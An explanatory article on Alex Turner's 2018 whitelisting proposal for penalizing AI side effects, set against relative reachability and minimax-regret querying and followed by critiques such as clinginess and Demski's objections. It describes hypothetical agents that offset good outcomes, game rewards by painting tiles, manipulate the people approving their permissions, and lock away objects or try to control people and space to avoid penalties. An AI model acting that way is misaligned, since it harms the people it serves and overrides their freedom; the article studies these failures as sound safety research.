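# Whitelisting as an Impact Measure: Alex Turner's 2018 Proposal and What Replaced It

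## The side-effect problem and the first attempts to measure impact, 2016 to mid-2018

Whitelisting is a method for keeping an artificial agent from doing unnecessary damage. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed it in June 2018. The agent learns a list of acceptable changes from examples and loses reward for causing any other change. Whitelisting is one of a family of proposals called impact measures, which score how much an agent changes the world so that designers can subtract the score from the agent's reward. They are meant to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task does not call for, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room.

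Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Reward covers only the present step, while *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. Many definitions of value multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay.

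Q-learning, the algorithm behind the experiments below, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. An action's effects count towards this estimate only if they affect the reward. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry slightly towards the sum of the reward just received and the highest entry for the next state. Over many attempts at a maze, these updates carry the reward for reaching the exit back to the entries for states near the entrance.

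### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of a side effect. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker.

A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer who thinks of those will miss something else. Amodei and colleagues attributed the problem to the form of the objective. If the reward depends on only one aspect of a large environment, the agent has no reason to preserve the rest and may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They expected such disruptions to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room tends to reflect what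 people wanted. They also noticed that side effects are much more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so a machine might learn a general penalty from many tasks and apply it to new ones.

At DeepMind, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In theirs, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A score hidden from the agent subtracts another 10 if the box ends up in a corner, so the reward it sees gives it no reason to take the longer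 route. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) reported in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that A2C and Rainbow, two leading learning algorithms of the time, both took irreversible actions.

### Subtracting a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form of the remedy as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a scaling factor that sets how much impact matters relative to the task.

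As an invented example of the formula, suppose the robot earns 50 for delivering the box, loses 1 for each move, and loses nothing for standing still. The path through the vase takes four moves and the path around it takes six. R counts the objects whose condition has changed by the end, so it is 1 if the robot delivers the box without breaking the vase and 2 if it breaks the vase too.

| Plan | Task score u | Changes R | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 5 | U at μ = 50 |
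|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 46 | 2 | **44** | 36 | −54 |
| Around the vase | 44 | 1 | 43 | **39** | −6 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With μ at 1, the robot still breaks the vase. At 5 it walks around the vase, and at 50 it never sets off, because the penalty for moving the box alone exceeds the reward for the delivery. Values from 2 to 44 work here, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases in particular are valuable.

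That range is comfortably wide only because the example is simple. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the machine does something useful, but they judged this unsafe. The AI might stay idle through a million small reductions, and the next one might take it past the safe zone into dangerous behaviour. They also warned that in some settings there may be no safe zone.

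### Change compared with what?

The simplest choice for R is state distance. It represents the world as a set of variables, such as the positions of objects, and adds up how far each has moved from its value in a reference state called the baseline.

An impact measure that uses the starting state as its baseline penalizes the agent for every change since it was switched on, including changes it didn't cause. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because such an agent will resist both the natural evolution of its environment and the actions of other people. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person about to eat a plate of sushi. The sushi was there at the start, so the agent has an incentive to take it away from the diner. Turner later called this kind of incentive clinginess.

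The inaction baseline removes that reason by comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, since in that world the sushi gets eaten anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version in which the AI is never switched on. They imagined the start signal passing through a noisy channel with a tiny chance of failure, so that the AI never switching on has a definite probability. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables (the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io) and penalizing the largest gap between the probabilities of any combination of values with the AI on and with it off. No single variable matters much, but they hoped that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

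But doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. If an agent is driving a car, inaction means a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that spilling coffee over the seats is negligible compared with a crash. The choice of variables matters too, because a spinning fan is a constant feature under one description of a room and a source of endless change under another.

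A deeper fault is that the distance is symmetric, so going from a whole vase to a broken one counts as much as the reverse. If a vase would have survived and the agent breaks it, the world differs from the baseline by one vase. If the vase would have broken and the agent saves it, the world also differs by one vase, and the agent receives the same penalty.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to show the effect of that symmetry. A vase sits on a conveyor belt that moves one cell after each of the agent's actions, and it breaks when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With state distance and the inaction baseline, the agent behaves as follows.

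1. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase.
2. The agent pushes the vase off the belt and collects its 50.
3. The vase is whole and the baseline vase is not. The agent pays a penalty for the mismatch at every remaining step.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, and the penalty stops. The 50 is already in hand.

Researchers call this behavior offsetting. The agent undoes a good result, or adds a bad one, to return the world to the baseline. Suppose 15 steps remain, the mismatch subtracts 1 per step from the agent's score, and breaking the vase takes one move that also subtracts 1. Keeping the vase safe leaves 50 − 15 = 35, while breaking it leaves 50 − 1 = 49. Adjusting the penalty's scale does not help here, though it did with the box and the vase. When the scale was below a certain threshold, the agent in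 the experiment rescued the vase and then put it back, and above that threshold it never touched the vase. Leike and colleagues had predicted both outcomes the year before.

Victoria Krakovna herself came to doubt how much the conveyor belt example shows. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety, she put much of the blame on the reward, which the agent gets once for taking the vase off the belt when it should get it for every step on which the vase is intact. (In her first draft of the environment, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly.) She also argued that some offsetting is desirable, since an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Filan replied that rewards of the kind she wanted are hard to write. Someone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patients to go on living and doing things, and it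 seems hopeless to list all of that in advance. The example is therefore still relevant, because impact measures are meant for designers who cannot specify everything they want.

Later work also used a third baseline, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing from then on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent no longer has a reason to break it. The agent also has no reason to close the door, since an open door has become the default. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) therefore suggested that a compromise that allows short-term offsetting may be preferable to either extreme.

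### Relative reachability

In June 2018, the same month as Turner's proposal, Krakovna and colleagues offered an alternative that measures lost options instead of distance. On this view, breaking a vase is bad because no later action can bring back the states in which it was whole.

The simplest version penalizes an agent that can no longer get back to the baseline state. That restores the asymmetry between breaking and saving, but it charges the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, named the result the "what the hell effect": after one irreversible act the agent has nothing further to lose. Relative reachability avoids this by checking every state. For each one it asks how much harder the state is to reach from the present situation S than from the baseline S′, and adds up the losses:

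d(S; S′) = Σₛ max(C(S′; s) − C(S; s), 0)

In a deterministic environment, the basic version sets C to 1 if the agent can reach state s and to 0 if it cannot. The formula replaces negative differences with zero, so the agent gets no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

A room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent's task is to do nothing. From the baseline, where both vases are whole, it could reach all four states.

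| What the agent has done | States it can still reach | States it has lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None | 0 |
| Broken the first vase | Only first broken; both broken | Both whole; only second broken | 2 |
| Broken both vases | Both broken | The other three | 3 |

Breaking a second vase still adds to the penalty after the first is broken. In the conveyor belt example, an agent that has saved the vase could still break it, so it keeps every option it had under the baseline. The penalty is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset.

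Krakovna and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on the pushed box, the vase on the belt, and the same belt with the vase replaced by sushi that the agent should leave alone.

| Measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| State distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
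| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Only relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed all three. These are tiny worlds designed to expose particular faults, and the program had full knowledge of them when it computed the penalties. A real agent could not list every possible state or easily simulate what would happen if it did nothing. The method also does not penalize harms that close off no options. In one refinement, C falls with the number of steps needed to reach a state, so that slow repairs count as losses. This can bring offsetting back in long episodes, because the saved vase is one move away from broken and a small penalty for that distance is added at every step.

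### The faults on Turner's list

Little had been written about impact measures when Turner began. Matthew Barnett found in 2019 that very little work had followed in the first five years after Stuart Armstrong's original suggestions, and his own attempt at a fairly comprehensive survey covered four papers. On 16 June 2018, ten days after Krakovna's post, Turner published his proposal in *Worrying about the Vase* under the screen name TurnTrout. It opens with the faults of earlier measures, especially state distance, which he considered in a crude form as the total displacement of all particles.

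He objected that an agent might cure cancer and then kill as many people as it had saved to keep its overall impact low. He also quoted Krakovna's point that the agent is penalized as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. He doubted that counting particles measured impact in any meaningful sense, because random events across the universe would swamp the count and nothing ties it to what happens on Earth. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and the planets drift from their orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone alive would be trivial in comparison.

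The remaining complaints are practical ones: designers could not customize the measures before deployment, adapt them afterwards, or compute them easily, and they had no safe way to preview what an agent would prefer to do. Some of this is unfair to Armstrong and Levinstein, who let designers pick the variables and compared probabilities to keep chaotic effects out. But the two complaints about incentives also apply to their version.

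Turner called relative reachability "a step in the right direction", but he doubted that anyone could apply it literally outside a gridworld. Because of entropy, the universe may never return to exactly the same configuration, whatever the agent does, and he was unsure at what level of detail an effect should count as reversible. His own proposal is based on what happens to objects instead. He claimed that it "falls prey to none of these" faults, though he granted that it had others.

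## The whitelisting proposal of June 2018

Turner later recalled that the core of whitelisting came to him within the first hour of thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He developed it over a few months in his spare time and extended it for a final project in Bayesian statistics.

### How the penalty works

1. The agent divides what it observes into separate objects.
2. For each object it keeps a probability distribution over classes. It might give one object a probability of 0.5 of being a chair, 0.3 of being a phone and 0.2 of being a computer.
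3. In training, the agent watches demonstrations of acceptable behavior. Every transition it sees there, such as dirty plate to clean plate, goes on the whitelist.
4. At work, the agent compares its beliefs about each object at one time step with its beliefs at the next. It loses reward in proportion to the probability that has moved between classes, unless the whitelist contains that transition.

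In a reply to a reader, Turner wrote the result as a new reward function:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and W is the whitelist. Since only the reward changes, many learning algorithms can use the method without modification.

The post describes the penalty in words but gives no formula, so the arithmetic here is illustrative. Suppose a robot bumps into an object it takes to be a vase.

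| Class | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Bowl | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Shards | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.85 |

Only "shards" has gained probability, so 0.75 moved there from "vase" and 0.10 from "bowl". If neither transition is on the whitelist and the penalty has a weight of 10, the robot loses 8.5 by breaking the vase. A detour takes two extra moves and loses only 1 per move, so the robot walks around the vase. At a weight of 2, the penalty would be 1.7, and the robot would break the vase. When several classes gain and several lose, the beliefs alone do not determine how much probability moved from one class to another. A designer then needs a rule for dividing it up, which the post does not specify.

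The robot's beliefs also shift when nothing has happened. In poor light, its confidence in "vase" might drop from 0.80 to 0.70 while its confidence in "bowl" rises by the same amount. At a weight of 10, that shift would incur a penalty of 1. Turner therefore reduced the penalty according to the probability that a shift came from noise, though he saw that this could let very slow damage go unpenalized.

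One reader worried that an agent already certain it would break a vase might incur no penalty if its beliefs didn't change when the vase broke. Turner answered that the penalty compares the agent's beliefs about the current state of the world at each of the two time steps. Before the collision, the agent believes the vase is whole, even if it is certain the vase will break.

The whitelist covers changes to objects rather than whole states of the world. Ten objects that can each belong to five classes have almost ten million possible arrangements, but there are only 20 transitions from one class to another. Turner compared this to a Bayesian network, which replaces one enormous table of joint probabilities with several small ones. However, whitelisting doesn't penalize changes that leave an object in the same class, so the robot may carry the vase to the far end of the house. Turner was unsure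 whether whitelisting should penalize such moves, and he expected the worst of them to cause penalized transitions anyway. For example, putting people into space without protection would soon kill them, which would change their class.

### Direction, chains and quotas

The whitelist is directed, so permission to turn a into b does not include permission to turn b into a. A demonstration of someone mending a vase adds shards → vase to the list, but not vase → shards. State distance could not make this distinction. In Krakovna's conveyor belt example, an agent with a whitelist incurs no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt, since the vase is still a vase, but it is penalized if it puts the vase back and lets it break.

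Turner also described the whitelist as "provably closed under transitivity", meaning that whenever it contains a → b and b → c, it also permits a → c. Suppose the demonstrations show people sawing logs into planks and building tables from planks. The agent is then not penalized for either step, so it can in effect turn logs into tables without penalty.

A commenter objected that this works only if the agent can carry out every transition and the effort involved doesn't matter. Going through b may be much harder than going straight from a to c. A machine that makes tables directly from logs would incur a penalty, although the result is the same. The commenter suggested that designers add the missing entries, which a computer can find easily. Turner accepted the point about effort. He said he had meant that anyone who accepts a → b and b → c should not reject a → c when it happens over time.

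The basic penalty compares the world only with its state a moment earlier. Turner suggested bringing in the inaction baseline by giving each transition a quota equal to the number of times it would have occurred if the agent had done nothing. If a cat would knock over and break two vases while the robot stood idle, the quota for vase → shards is two, and the penalty starts with the third broken vase. Turner wrote that such an agent would do no worse than an idle one, but that this might still be undesirable. Because the quota does not distinguish between vases, the robot could save one from the cat and break another without penalty. The agent also needs a reasonably accurate model of what would have happened if it had done nothing.

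### Whitelisting in latent space

A class-based whitelist does not detect changes that leave an object in the same class, such as bad scratches on a table. Turner regarded classes as a rough way to specify which objects may change and how. His second version drops classes and represents each object as a point in a latent space, a learned space of number vectors. He thought it reasonable to expect similar objects to lie close together in this space, but he wanted further investigation.

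A change is now a move from a point z₁ to a point z₂. The whitelist stores the start and end of every move in the demonstrations, and the agent scores a new move by its distance from the nearest listed one:

Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)]

The minimum is taken over all listed changes, and d is the straight-line distance. Turner suggested picturing the listed changes as "one-way wormholes". The score is the distance from the object's old position to a wormhole's entrance, plus the distance from that wormhole's exit to the object's new position.

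Take a space with two dimensions and a whitelist with a single entry, from (0, 0) to (3, 0).

| Observed change | Distance to listed start | Distance to listed end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (3, 0), the listed change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) → (3.1, 0), a near match | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (3, 0) → (0, 0), the reverse | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 0) → (0, 0), no movement | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (10, 0) → (10, 0), no movement | 10 | 7 | 17 |

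The first three rows come out as Turner intended. His post does not check cases like the last two, which expose a difficulty. An object that stays still always scores at least 3, because its distances to the two ends of the listed change must add up to at least the distance between those ends. The object at (10, 0) scores 17, almost three times as much as the forbidden reversal.

Turner offered the formula for observed changes, so a designer could leave out objects that have not moved. But with noisy recognition, nearly every object will seem to move a little at each step. A flicker from (10, 0) to (10.01, 0) scores 17.01, and the total for a room full of such objects would far exceed the vase's score.

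One possible repair, also absent from the post, is to add a whitelist entry for every point that stays where it is. The score can then never exceed the distance the object has moved. The flicker scores 0.01, the near match still scores 0.3, and the reversal scores 3. But a permitted change is now penalized if the agent sees it happen in stages. Three moves of length 1 from (0, 0) to (3, 0) score 3 in total, while the same change in one step scores 0. This is an example of why closing the whitelist under transitivity is trickier in latent space, as Turner had conceded to the commenter.

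Turner still preferred a single descriptive latent space to a more elaborate set of rules. A reader had proposed separate grades of permission, so that an agent could handle a book freely but would have to keep it legible and within reach. Turner thought the latent space would capture such gradations by itself, and his rule of thumb was that a solution with more pieces is less likely to work. He also thought the latent version would let designers preview an agent's preferences safely. The post gives no procedure for this, but he presumably had in mind that many models of this kind can turn a point in the space back into a picture.

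### The gridworld test

Turner ran the experiment in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of at most 5×5 cells. He compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with one that also received the whitelist penalty. Both were rewarded for reaching the goal square as quickly as possible, and the task reward did not penalize breaking objects.

The program simulated the agents' vision. For each object, it drew a confidence in the true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. Turner raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At the highest setting, roughly one reading in twenty falls below 0.5. A Bayesian method then estimated whether a shift in belief reflected a real change or only noise.

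| | Ordinary Q-learning | Q-learning with a whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Objects broken in 100 levels | More than 80 | None at reasonable noise, almost none at the rest |
| Levels failed | None | None at reasonable noise, at most 10 at the rest |

The whitelisting agent broke far fewer objects than the ordinary agent, but almost any penalty for breakage would have produced this gap, because the ordinary agent had no reason to avoid a vase. A designer who wrote "lose 10 points for each broken vase" would expect much the same result. The test does show that the method can tolerate some unreliable recognition, but the agent's caution makes it fail a few levels when the noise grows.

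Turner supplied the classes himself, so the experiment could not show whether an agent can divide a real room into suitable objects. He described no people or other moving things in the grids, so clinginess could not appear. He did not compare whitelisting with state distance or relative reachability, and he reported no test of the latent-space version.

### The advantages Turner claimed

The main argument for a whitelist is that leaving something off it is safer than leaving something off a list of forbidden effects. An agent may short out a socket if its designer forgot to forbid that, whereas an agent whose whitelist omits slicing bread leaves the loaf alone. Turner wrote that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". A commenter noted that people in computer security prefer whitelists for the same reason. The argument covers only harm that changes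 an object's class, and it assumes that the demonstrations contain no accidents. If a cup slips and breaks in a training video, cup → shards goes on the whitelist.

Turner also hoped to prevent some reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. In his example, an agent has a can of blue spray paint and must find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. The whitelist does not contain red tile → blue tile, so the agent receives a penalty for each tile it paints. It will still paint a tile if the reward it gains by doing so exceeds the penalty, for example if painting saves ten moves that would each lose it 1 point and the penalty is 5.

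Counting changes to objects also helps separate side effects from wanted consequences. Turner quoted the case of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. The AI should not tear down neighboring houses for materials, but the family's circumstances should improve greatly, so a rule against all large effects would be wrong. A whitelist can permit the transitions involved in building and omit those involved in demolition. The family's better prospects are not a transition between classes of object, so the agent receives no penalty for them.

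Turner made more modest claims about two other problems. Designers could whitelist events in distant stars so that supernovae would not dominate the penalty. He called this an improvement but not a solution. An agent with some foresight would learn to avoid actions that tend to cause unlisted transitions, but whitelisting does not make the training itself safe, since the agent may break vases while it learns.

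Turner also suggested using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, to predict both an action's value and the transitions it would cause. If one unlisted transition blocked many otherwise rewarding plans, the agent could ask a person for permission to add it to the whitelist. Turner wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer, because an agent that benefits from approval has a reason to manipulate the person it asks.

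### Asking about features

Researchers at the University of Michigan had already worked out in detail which question such an agent should ask. Singh (2017) presented the work at a workshop the year before Turner's post, under the title *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. A commenter brought the full paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, July 2018), to Turner's attention. It describes the world by features, such as the cleanliness of each carpet and the position of each box. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It treats the remaining, unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

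The agent then looks for the best policy that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The planner enforces this by requiring the expected number of visits to every such state to be zero. The agent therefore won't make a forbidden change for any reward, whereas Turner's agent will make one if the reward is large enough.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes require opening a door and moving a box that might hold something fragile. The slowest goes around the boxes and through the same door. The robot does not know which of these changes the user would mind. A third box and another door are not on any route it would ever choose, so the algorithm drops them before selecting what to ask the user.

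The robot may query the user once, about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues chose the query by minimax regret. A query's regret is how much worse the robot does after asking it than it would have done after asking a different one. The robot calculates the largest regret each query could lead to across the user's possible answers, and picks the query whose largest regret is smallest.

In an invented example with k = 1, the known safe route costs 10, a route over the carpet costs 4, and a route that moves a box costs 7.

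| Question | Worst case | Cost after asking | Cost after the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | Carpet locked, box free | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| May I move the box? | Carpet free, box locked | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot asks about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. There was always a path without carpets, so the robot could finish safely without asking anything. The algorithm always found a query as good as the one from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a faster, greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, and the choice hardly mattered when it could ask about nearly all of them.

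Another example included doors that the robot may open if it closes them again before the end. The greedy method used both of its questions on one door, to find out whether the robot was allowed to open it and whether the robot had to close it afterwards. The minimax method used its questions on the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one more step.

Turner acknowledged that the Michigan method guarantees obedience to its whitelist, but he saw several advantages in his own. His agent works out what counts as an effect from its beliefs about objects, while the Michigan agent needs a complete list of features. He asked how an agent outside a toy world would decide whether a door slightly ajar counts as open. His method also does not need a complete model of the environment, and it still lets the agent act when every available plan has an effect that isn't on the whitelist.

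Those differences are real, but the first is smaller than it looks because somebody has to give Turner's agent a way to recognize objects. In his experiment, he supplied the object classes directly. He also claimed an advantage in environments with random outcomes. The Michigan mathematics allows for such outcomes too, although a rule that forbids any chance of a locked change may leave the robot with nothing it can do.

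The two lists also protect different things. A feature belongs to a particular object, so a user can lock the heirloom vase and free the chipped one beside it, while a class-based whitelist treats both as vases. The Michigan robot will not move a box without permission, but Turner's agent can move it without penalty as long as it remains a box. However, Turner's list immediately covers a vase that nobody has mentioned. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a survey of remedies within a longer paper, classifies the Michigan work as a constraint on an agent's actions, separate from methods that minimize deviations from a baseline.

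Sometimes no policy satisfies a strict constraint. In the 2018 paper, the robot could then ask about every unknown feature, which might exhaust the user's patience. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case with an algorithm that finds a safe policy, or proves that none exists, while asking about as few potential side effects as possible.

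## What was found wrong with it, June and July 2018

Turner listed most of the faults himself in the post that proposed whitelisting, roughly from easiest to hardest, and readers added more in the comments. The easier problems concern whether the agent can recognize what has happened to an object, and better engineering might solve them. Clinginess came last on his list, and within two weeks it had made him worry about whether impact measures in general were feasible.

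### Changes the agent fails to notice

The penalty works only if the agent can track each object over time. When a vase disappears from the camera's view, the agent has to work out whether the vase left the frame or ceased to exist. It also has to understand that objects keep affecting each other while it looks elsewhere. Otherwise it could set a vase rolling towards the edge of a table, turn away, and later mistake the shards for a new object. Turner expected existing software for separating and tracking objects in video to do most of this.

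The correction for noise can remove most of the penalty for slow damage. In the earlier example, breaking a vase moved 0.85 of probability and drew a penalty of 8.5. Suppose damp ruins the vase over 85 steps, moving 0.01 at each step, and the correction treats each shift as 95% likely to be noise. The total penalty is then 85 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.43. Turner thought this problem would disappear for an agent whose beliefs were accurate enough to need no correction, and he presumed that an advanced agent's beliefs would be.

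### Categories that miss the harm

An agent that passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still classified as a hard drive. Turner saw no sensible way to represent this kind of loss, even in latent space. He was relying on the agent's categories to cover the vast majority of bad side effects, at least indirectly. Pollution, for example, may not change any object's class at first, but it generally leads to changes that incur penalties, whereas a wiped drive may never lead to such changes.

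The agent's categories can also change. In an ontological crisis, an agent reorganizes its picture of the world and its old goals no longer clearly apply. In Turner's example, the whitelist discourages the agent from breaking up a tile floor until the agent comes to see the floor as many separate tiles. Lifting out a tile doesn't turn any tile into something else, so the agent no longer regards it as a side effect.

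Turner had at first been optimistic about this problem. He thought it clear that the old and new ontologies should give the same score to the same world, and he then found that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written about the idea at length. But this requirement only states what a good translation would achieve. Turner thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist survives a change of ontology, even if someone identified the correct translation.

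Rohin Shah (writing as rohinmshah, 2018) raised a more basic doubt in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*. He did not want to assume that anyone could point to a part of an AI's architecture as its ontology.

### Tiles and traffic lights

Shah liked the method's caution, but he worried about how it would generalize. Someone who wants to let an agent paint tiles has to permit red → blue, blue → red, red → yellow and so on. Six colors need 30 entries, and the demonstrations will not show them all, so the agent has to infer the rest from a few examples. But if it infers that any tile may change to any color, it is hard to see what stops it from making the same inference about traffic lights, where being allowed to change red to green should not mean being allowed to change green to red.

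Turner replied that he might have to "bite the paintbucket". In latent space, one permitted paint job might reduce the penalty for others without removing it. He did not see how to expect sensible generalization beyond that and was unsure how much it mattered.

Complete demonstrations would not solve the problem either. Footage of an ordinary junction shows traffic lights changing from green to yellow, yellow to red and red to green, so all three transitions go on the whitelist. An agent could then switch the lights at any time without penalty, because each entry records what changed but not when or why.

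Turner also warned that a whitelist that is too narrow could leave people stuck in a tolerable world that falls well short of what they could have had. Asking people to approve additions would help, but they could make mistakes, so he wanted the agent to notice when an approved addition might not produce what they intended.

### Clinginess and stasis

Turner called an agent clingy if it tries to prevent other people's effects as well as its own. Whitelisting agents are clingy because the basic penalty depends only on what has changed, whoever changed it.

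In an invented example, a household robot loses 10 points for every cup that turns into shards, and the family breaks about one cup a month. The robot can expect to lose 120 points a year from cups it didn't break. It therefore locks the cupboard, which takes one move, loses it 1 point and keeps the cups inside intact.

Turner called the extreme form of this "stasis." If the penalty is large enough relative to the reward, the easiest way for the agent to prevent unlisted transitions may be to put every relevant object into protective storage and then pursue its goal around it. He noted that a whitelisting agent should at least have no incentive to take people apart for their atoms, a standard worry about powerful AI. It may still have an incentive to keep them from doing anything. A smaller penalty would weaken this incentive, but also the protection for the vase.

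An obvious repair is to penalize the agent only for what it caused. Turner doubted that anyone could say what that means, and he used a small forest fire in California to explain why. He asked at what point people can truly say that they did not start it:

1. Their actions start it immediately and visibly.
2. Their actions start it at some distance in time or space.
3. They deliberately persuade someone else to start it.
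4. They incite someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably.
5. They set off a fairly complex chain of events that convinces someone to start it.
6. They set off a butterfly effect, a tiny disturbance that grows, and it starts the fire.
7. They set off a butterfly effect that convinces someone to start it, whether or not that person was already inclined to.

Turner could find no significant difference between these cases when they were taken literally. In each one, the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise. He suspected that people regard some effects as beyond their control only because they cannot foresee them. An agent that foresaw everything could not dismiss any effect for that reason, so it would have a reason to control every person and process that might lead to a penalty. He called the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures".

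The inaction baseline helps with part of this. If the family would have broken twelve cups anyway, those twelve fall within the quota and the robot has no reason to lock them up. But suppose the robot cooks dinner, guests come because of it, and they break three more. Those three exceed the quota, because no guests would have come if the robot had done nothing. The robot loses 30, so it again has a reason to lock the cupboard before anyone arrives. Turner wrote in the comments that people want to be free to respond to what the agent does, and that a baseline in which the agent does nothing doesn't account for this.

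### Demski's critique

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski considered clinginess the most damning of the faults. He thought that adding a safeguard to an AI that already shares human goals should not give it bad goals. Whitelisting fails this test badly, because the combined system would seek to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. It might try to take control of all the space it could ever reach, in order to install impact-reducing measures there.

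He also argued that no choice of time horizon would fix the method. If the penalty covers only the immediate effects of actions, the agent has no incentive to keep vases from falling over after it finishes its task. If the penalty covers long-term effects, the agent may hold everything still, or do its task and then make the world look as if it hadn't. It might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill the patient, because a living person would go on to cause many changes that aren't on the whitelist.

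The two problems are closely connected in Turner's gridworld agent. Q-learning includes future penalties in the value of an action, so the agent will avoid nudging a vase if the nudge would make it fall before the episode ends. Counting future penalties would also make the agent lock up the cups, and it would still ignore a vase that falls after the episode ends.

Demski also noticed that penalizing shifts in belief discourages learning. Suppose a robot in a dark room thinks an object is equally likely to be a vase or a bowl. When it turns on a lamp and sees a vase, half of the probability moves from "bowl" to "vase". With a penalty weight of 10, the robot could be penalized 5 for looking, even though nothing in the room has changed class. Turner had also noticed this, but he considered it part of the separate problem of getting agents to want accurate beliefs.

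Their longest disagreement was about whether work like this belonged in the field. Turner had written that he was fairly confident whitelisting would contribute to short- and mid-term safety, but skeptical that it would hold up in much more capable systems. Demski took this to mean that the method might suit housecleaning robots but fail at some point before AI reached superintelligence. He feared that a large literature on such methods would create a false sense of security. He also thought such a literature might divert money meant for preventing human extinction and leave outsiders unable to tell which problems researchers had solved.

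Turner answered that research advances in small steps and that the two kinds of work need not compete. He said someone concerned with present-day robots might follow the argument for whitelisting, see how it fails, and better understand how hard the problem is. He also pointed out that when he began, nobody had identified clinginess as the central difficulty and little had been written on the subject. Another commenter warned that shutting out near-term researchers would antagonize them and tempt them to exaggerate how well their ideas scale.

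Demski agreed that research has to be incremental. He said he would not have objected if Turner had presented whitelisting as something interesting that doesn't work, and he later apologized for his tone. Their technical views were similar. Turner thought that whitelisting with an inaction baseline came close to what people want at any level of capability, as long as the agent was alone in its environment.

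### Offsetting returns

Turner had claimed that whitelisting avoids offsetting, including in his cancer-cure example. Krakovna was not convinced, because she thought this depended on whether the whitelist covered all the important long-term consequences of success, such as longer lives, and covering them all seemed hard.

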